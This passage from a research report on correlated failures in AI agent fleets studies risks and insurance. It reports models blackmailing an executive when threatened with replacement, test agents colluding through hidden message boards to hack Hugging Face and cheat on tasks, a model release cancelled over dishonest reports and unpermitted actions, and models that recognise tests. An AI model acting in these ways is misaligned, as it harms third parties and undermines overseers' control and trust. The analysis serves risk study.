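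Changing the second agent's model weakened the association in all three layouts, but choosing a model from a different company made no consistent further difference. The *odds ratio* is a better measure here than the raw percentages because Ministral 8B is weaker and often fails alone. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, and it equals 1 if the agents fail independently. In the handoff, the odds ratio was about 780 for two copies of the same model, 130 for two models from one company and 110 for models from two companies. The last two figures are too close to tell apart.

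Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they switched from their planned statistic to another after seeing the data. The planned statistic also shows the strongest association between copies of the same model. The result about companies is less certain because it relies on only one substitute model of each kind, and both substitutes differ from Mistral Small in ability as well as origin. Still, it suggests that agents from two companies can be far from independent.

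### Successive tasks

The agents' failures on successive missions were almost independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether a failure on one mission made failures on the next few more likely. They reported the result as a design effect, where 1 means that correlation between missions adds nothing to the variance. The largest design effect was about 1.15. At that value, 6,000 missions provide as much information as about 5,200 independent ones.

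This supports the distinction between shared and unrelated inputs, but only under steady conditions. The experiment took about four hours on one day, so it could not show how failure rates vary from day to day. It was also too small to detect the tiny correlations that can dominate the daily total in a fleet with 10 million runs.

The failures were broken business rules rather than coercion, and they occurred in about two missions in five, far more often than one run in a million. Copies may misread a refund policy in the same way without being equally likely to threaten someone. The researchers also used a low sampling temperature, which makes the model choose the most likely tokens more often and probably made the copies behave more alike.

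In a smaller test with the stronger model Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second, the failure rates fell to 1.7% and 5.9%. Mistral failed in all 33 missions where Grok failed, and in 80 others where Grok did not. The failures were still strongly associated, even though both agents failed in only 29% of the missions where either did.

### Errors shared by different models

Some pairs of models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than other pairs do. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which pairs would. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and compressed the replies with a file-compression program. If two models' replies take much less space when compressed together than separately, the models share patterns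 in how they write. The researchers repeated the process with scrambled text to discount similarities that came only from using the same characters.

They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often each of the 703 possible pairs chose the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than chance would predict. Similarity in the meaning of the replies barely predicted shared errors, as the pairs closest in meaning averaged 0.141 and those furthest apart averaged 0.139.

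Writing patterns are modestly related to shared errors. After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou compared existing models rather than changing one and observing the effect. The models also answered questions without using tools, whereas agents use them.

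Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test gives more direct evidence about coercion. When models faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, those from five companies blackmailed the executive in most samples, so a customer who split its work between them would have had little protection in that scenario. When models faced only the threat of replacement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never blackmailed him, but models from the other four companies often did. Models from different companies may therefore fail together in one situation and behave quite differently in another, even when both involve a planned shutdown.

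### Events that could reach many agents

Insurers have reason to study such triggers because one event could produce claims from thousands of customers. Trout and colleagues divide the sources of this risk into three classes. A *single point of failure* is something many agents depend on, such as a model provider. *Correlation* means that the same outside trigger affects separate deployments. *Systemic* risk comes from interactions between agents.

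Their classes can be applied to possible triggers for coercion:

| Possible trigger | Class | How it could increase coercion |
|---|---|---|
| A provider announces that it will retire a model | Single point of failure | Agents read about their own replacement |
| A widely used application changes its system prompt | Single point of failure | The new wording permits harsher tactics or drops a ban on threats |
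| A provider releases a new version of a model | Single point of failure | Many agents switch to a model with a different rate of coercion |
| A planted instruction spreads from agent to agent | Correlation | Many agents receive the same malicious request |
| Agents contact one another | Systemic interaction | Agents pass on secrets, goals or tactics |

Trout and colleagues do not link any of these triggers to coercion, so the last column is conjecture. The blackmail test supports the first trigger, because the threat of replacement alone was often enough to prompt blackmail. If a retirement notice made conflicts 100 times as common for a day in the three-factor example, and nothing else changed, the number of affected runs would rise from 9.6 to 960.

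That is probably too pessimistic. The executive in the test could cancel the shutdown, but a customer's employee usually can't reverse a provider's decision to retire a model, so threatening the employee would achieve little. Recent Claude models also never blackmailed anyone in the test.

The evidence for the second trigger is more direct, because some models resorted to blackmail much more often when given permissive instructions. Trout and colleagues warn that one badly configured setting in a popular application could affect all its customers at once. They cite a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce that exposed every agent on the platform to theft of customer data. If a similar flaw revealed private records to the agents themselves, many of them would gain leverage at the same time.

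A new model version can change behaviour across an entire customer base, as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o did when it made the model too flattering. Even a version without a fault can raise the risk. A model that is better at searching files will also find more secrets, which would increase the second factor in the calculation even if the model were no more willing to use them.

### How concentrated the market is

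The effect of these triggers depends on how many agents they reach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so the largest of the three must have more than a quarter, although its customers don't all use the same model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud services that agents run on.

A complete cloud outage would mostly stop agents from working, and so from coercing anyone. A partial failure could be worse, because many agents would keep running and encounter the same errors. In earlier experiments, runs with errors had far more unsafe steps, though none of the unsafe behaviours was a threat.

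Each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Both practices limit how far a fault can spread. Backups help much more against outages than against coercion, because an outage is obvious, while a developer may not notice threats in time to switch.

A malicious instruction planted in a message may work on several companies' models. Researchers have demonstrated instructions that spread from agent to agent, but as of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of none that had persisted or caused a major loss. They attribute this partly to rapid updates, since developers replace much of the technology every few months.

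Contact between agents has already produced odd behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2023, people prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing Chat then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out again. More recently, people have let their personal agents use social networks built for AI agents. Some of these agents tried to police each other or reinforced each other's flawed reasoning, and some continued conversations without human oversight for at least nine days.

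### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing contacted each other without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work independently. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer.

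Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. While looking for another way to pass, one agent discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used. It left a message asking for help, and other agents found it.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. In less than a week, they sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

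OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part. But participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% once one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems. If each of the 533 agents active in that period had an independent 20% chance of joining, about 107 would have joined, and the chance of 480 or more (90%) joining would be practically zero.

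The discovery acted as a shared trigger, but it came from an agent rather than an outside event. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. In one example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

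A few agents had a lot of influence. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others, sometimes under considerable pressure, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. This pressure was on software, and the attack itself was hacking rather than coercion of a person.

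### When the rate depends on the size of the fleet

Contact between agents can also make the per-run rate grow with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 10 million chance of opening a channel that the others can find, and that 1% of all agents misbehave once a channel exists. With 100,000 agents running at once, about ten are expected to misbehave. With a million, about 950 are, because ten times as many agents could join in and a channel is almost ten times as likely to exist.

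The expected count is still *Np*, but *p* now changes with *N*. An analyst who measured *p* with 100,000 agents and multiplied it by a million would predict about 100 cases instead of 950. A small trial can therefore miss this risk even if it reproduces each agent's tasks perfectly.

The Hugging Face incident had some precedent. Agents had been leaving messages in the same store during training since May. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store in early July, but new agents soon started leaving them again. The agent that created the main board did not know that others had opened a different one a few hours earlier. Fortune also reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, in a similar sequence of events (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

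These cases show that agents can influence one another on a large scale, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI was running internal tests with reduced safeguards, on tasks that required hacking and often had no solution. It also trains some agents to work together, and believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. An email agent has a different task, but it can reach other agents by email, so it would not need to discover a hidden channel.

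Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the board or joined the attack, so they learned little about the thousands that did neither. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. They caught several of its errors and expect they missed others.

### Teams of cooperating agents

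Agents can also behave worse together when their contact is authorised. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both.

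The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught. A second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of single agents:

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
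| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a model's result on one task would not have predicted its result on the other. Tests of single agents would not have revealed the gap either.

In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the complete software, to notice that it could harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. By contrast, if nine agents each had an independent 50% chance of noticing and fixing a danger, at least one would do so in 99.8% of projects. Each programmer on the teams tended to stay within its own part of the job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term psychologists use for bystanders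 who each leave it to someone else to help.

The gap on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 when the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, and consistently explained part of it only for Opus 4.7.

Making agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat was also unreliable, though it helped some models on the sepsis task. The best remedy was to have the manager first write down the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. This raised the average score on the sepsis task by 32 points, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. On the news task, it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

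The study covers only Claude models and does not test coercion. A team might ignore a colleague's threatening email just as it ignored unsafe software. But dividing the work could make threats rarer, for example if the agent that reads about an affair never learns of the planned shutdown. Because the effect could go either way, a team's rate of coercion has to be measured by testing the team.

### Evidence from ordinary use

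The evidence that AI agents fail together is strongest for agents that receive the same task or influence one another. It is much weaker for agents that work separately for different customers, as most of the fleet in the running example would. No one has measured how correlated coercion is among agents working this way.

This is part of a wider shortage of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Even for deliberate uses of AI in crimes such as fraud and blackmail, it finds many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The Hugging Face incident happened after the report appeared in February, but it took place in a company's internal tests, so it does little to reduce that shortage.

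Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This could make runs fail or succeed together. If every copy behaves well because it recognises the same test, thousands of successful runs may all depend on one cue, and the copies could all behave differently when that cue is missing.

The frequency of the triggers is just as uncertain. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools. They estimate that at most 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge from interactions between agents.

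## Detection, repair and diversity of models

At ten affected runs a day, the fleet in the running example would produce 3,650 in a year and 36,500 in a decade. Those totals are correct only if the daily rate stays constant. But reports of threats would probably lead to repairs, and each new version of a model could have a different rate of coercion.

### Cases before a repair

The number of cases a fault causes is the number per day multiplied by the days it takes to notice and fix it. Suppose the operator learns of one case in ten and needs a week to repair the fault. With ten cases a day, the first report arrives after one day on average, so the fault lasts eight days and causes about 80 cases.

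More generally, let *c* be the number of cases a day, *d* the share that the operator notices and *R* the repair time in days. The first report takes 1/(*cd*) days on average, so

cases before repair = *c* × [1/(*cd*) + *R*] = 1/*d* + *cR*

The first term doesn't depend on how common the cases are. If the operator notices one in ten, about ten cases occur up to the first report, whether that takes minutes or months:

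| Cases a day | Average wait for the first report | Cases up to the first report | Cases during a week's repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 days | 10 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 day | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 10 | 7,000 | 7,010 |

Better detection therefore helps most when faults are rare, and faster repair helps most when they are common. The operator may notice fewer blackmail cases than the assumed one in ten, because victims with a secret to protect have a reason not to report them. If the operator noticed only one in 100, the total in the middle row would rise from 80 to 170.

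Most of the harm can still occur after a partial repair. If the repair removes 90% of the risk, one case a day still occurs. Over the rest of the year, that adds 357 cases, more than four times as many as occurred before the repair.

New versions can also bring new faults. If a company released six versions a year and each began with the same fault, the annual total would be 480. Real rates would differ between versions and could rise. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 because the model had become worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is coercion, but they show that operators can't assume each new version will be safer than the last.

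### How long real faults have lasted

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users.

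OpenAI's tests before release had not stopped the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it gave the trial more weight than the testers' concerns.

Less obvious faults can last longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes. The first reduced the amount of reasoning the model did by default. The second contained a bug that made it keep discarding its earlier reasoning, and the third told it to write less. The table shows how many coercive runs the fleet in the running example would produce while each fault lasted, although none of these faults involved coercion:

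| Change | Time until reversed or fixed | Affected runs at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | about 5 days | 50 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 34 days | 340 |
| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | 15 days | 150 |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | 4 days | 40 |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The 34 days also include time the company spent deciding what to do, because it had reduced the reasoning deliberately and hoped users would adjust the setting themselves.

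Coercion could be harder to spot than any of these faults. Hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery, whereas if a fault raised the rate of coercion tenfold, to one in 100,000, coercion would still occur in only 100 of the fleet's 10 million daily runs. But one credible report of blackmail should alarm a company more than many complaints about forgetfulness.

A warning also has to lead to action. OpenAI acknowledged after the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had such signs weeks before the breach.

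### Repair and shared triggers

Repair is much less effective against a shared trigger. In the earlier example, a trigger that occurs on one day in 1,000 causes about 10,000 cases that day. If the cases were spread evenly over the day, an operator who noticed one in ten would have the first report within about 90 seconds. But even a repair that took only a day would be finished after all the cases had occurred.

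Without repairs, the steady fault and the trigger each cause an average of 10,000 cases in 1,000 days. Repairing the steady fault as described above reduces its total to 80. The trigger has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in that time, so even if the operator eliminates it after the first bad day, it causes about 6,300 cases on average. Two fleets with the same daily average before repairs can therefore differ in total cases by a factor of about 80.

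Gradual releases can reduce the damage when an update triggers the coercion. Anthropic now plans to use them for changes that might make Claude Code less capable. Suppose an operator first gives a new version to 1% of the fleet's runs, and the new version coerces someone in one run in 1,000. It would cause 100 cases a day instead of 10,000, and the first report would arrive after about two and a half hours. At a rate of one in a million, however, the first report would take 100 days on average. A gradual release also would not stop a fraudulent email that reaches every inbox at once.

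### Four model families instead of one

An operator could also limit the number of coercive runs on a bad day by using several models. Suppose the fleet's runs are divided equally among four model families, each with its own trigger. As before, each trigger occurs on one day in 1,000 and leads to coercion in one in 1,000 of that family's runs. The triggers are independent, and there is no coercion on days without a trigger.

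| | One family | Four families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected affected runs a day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a bad day | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Affected runs on a typical bad day | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Average time between bad days | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| Chance of a year without coercion | 69% | 23% |

If every threat does the same amount of harm, the two fleets do equal harm in the long run. The fleet with four model families does less when harm grows faster than the number of cases. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of cases, a day with 10,000 cases does 16 times as much harm as a day with 2,500. Bad days are four times as common with four families, so that fleet's total harm is a quarter of the other's.

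Harm could grow this way if many victims needed help at once. A response team that can help 3,000 people a day could handle any one of the four triggers, and two triggers would coincide only about once every 460 years. With a single model family, about 7,000 people would go without help every 2.7 years.

The benefit disappears if a small number of cases is enough to cause the harm. If 100 threatened officials could swing a vote, any of the four triggers would be enough, so dividing the fleet would make that outcome four times as common. Dividing the fleet also doesn't help a company that considers even one threat unacceptable, because spreading the same risk over more models leaves it with fewer years without a threat. Such a company should try to make coercion rarer instead.

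The example also assumes that the four model families have separate triggers, but agents built on different companies' models can fail together. If all four families shared half of their trigger days, dividing the fleet among them would reduce the squared harm by about 38% instead of 75%.

Adding models can also raise the fleet's average rate of coercion. If three of the families had a steady rate of one in a million and the fourth had a rate of one in 100,000, the fleet would have 32.5 affected runs a day instead of ten. Blackmail rates in Anthropic's 2025 test ranged from zero to 96% across models, so an operator's choice of models may matter more than the number of models.

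Repairs also become harder. Suppose each of the four families has its own steady fault, causing 2.5 cases a day. Each fault would cause about ten cases up to the first report and 17.5 during the week's repair, for a total of 110 across the families. A single fault causing ten cases a day would cause 80. The operator could narrow this gap by checking all four families after the first report about any of them.

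### How insurers treat shared losses

Insurers have to plan for bad years as well as average ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one insurer pays $10,000 for every affected run and that nobody repairs anything. The last column shows the annual cost that the insurer would exceed in only about one year in 100:

| | Average cost a year | One-in-100-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | $36.5 million | $38 million |
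| One family with a trigger | $36.5 million | $200 million |
| Four families with separate triggers | $36.5 million | $125 million |

An insurer that charges only enough to cover its average losses needs a large reserve to pay claims in a bad year. Trout and colleagues point out that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require more capital, which makes cover more expensive. Their proposed premium formula therefore accounts for average loss and variability separately. It estimates the average loss from the cost of an incident, its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the type of system and the industry, and adds a charge for *accumulation risk*, the chance that one cause produces losses for many customers at once.

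They think this risk is currently low or manageable for AI, but expect it to grow quickly. Some of them have a commercial interest in the subject, including the lead author, who works for a company that develops a standard for insuring AI agents.

For now, insurers mainly control accumulation risk with policy limits and exclusions. Limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars, and specialist AI policies offer up to $50 million. A limit reduces the insurer's losses most when one customer suffers most of the harm. If all 10,000 cases on a trigger day affected one customer, a $50 million limit would halve the insurer's $100 million bill. If the cases were spread evenly over 1,000 customers, each would claim $100,000, and the insurer would pay the full $100 million.

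Exclusions can remove coverage for a shared cause of loss from every policy. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One version applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms. Seven insurers account for over 60% of the filings, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents.

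In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the exposure was still in policies that don't mention AI. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that several cyber insurers are reviewing their wording, and that one question is whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL already sell cover for particular AI failures, such as false outputs, but the examples Rooprai and Saini give don't include coercion.

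John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. He said that there had been very few claims so far and that the industry needed to understand how the risks add up. But a fleet of agents with a rare trigger would also have few claims in most years.

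Trout and colleagues prefer narrower exclusions for failures that begin with a model provider. But without detailed logs, an insurer often can't tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. Policies also have to define what counts as a single event. If one faulty update leads to 10,000 threats, the payout could depend on whether a court counts one event or 10,000. Insurers had a similar dispute over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

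Past claims aren't enough to estimate the largest losses, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to work through detailed scenarios. Each scenario would describe how a failure spreads and estimate the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurance as a precedent. By the 1970s, insurers were rating the risk of nuclear incidents accurately with very little data, which they credit partly to inspections and specialist engineers. But the reactors being inspected changed slowly, whereas an AI agent may have a new model before its insurance policy comes up for renewal.

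### Fast patches and backup providers

AI companies can repair their products much faster than most industries can, which is one reason for optimism. Trout and colleagues contrast AI with toxic substances, which can harm people for years before anyone makes a claim. Most application developers can also switch to their backup provider.

Frequent updates add risk, because each one can trigger a bad day. Suppose a fleet receives an update every 20 days and one update in 50 causes a bad day. That gives one bad day in 1,000, as in the earlier example. Updating twice as often would double the number of bad days, unless the smaller updates were also safer. The GPT-4o and Claude Code faults all came from changes the companies intended as improvements.

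Even if the operator notices the threats in time to switch to a backup model, the backup may have the same fault. Moving every run to one backup also puts the whole fleet on a single model again, perhaps one the operator has tested less.

Trout and colleagues argue that current protections, such as limits on request rates, mostly help individual organisations manage their workload. They propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate large groups of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. In the single-family example, stopping the fleet an hour after the first report would limit a bad day to about 430 affected runs instead of 10,000, if the threats were spread evenly over the day. If a fraudulent email provoked most of them within a few minutes, the fleet would stop too late to prevent them.
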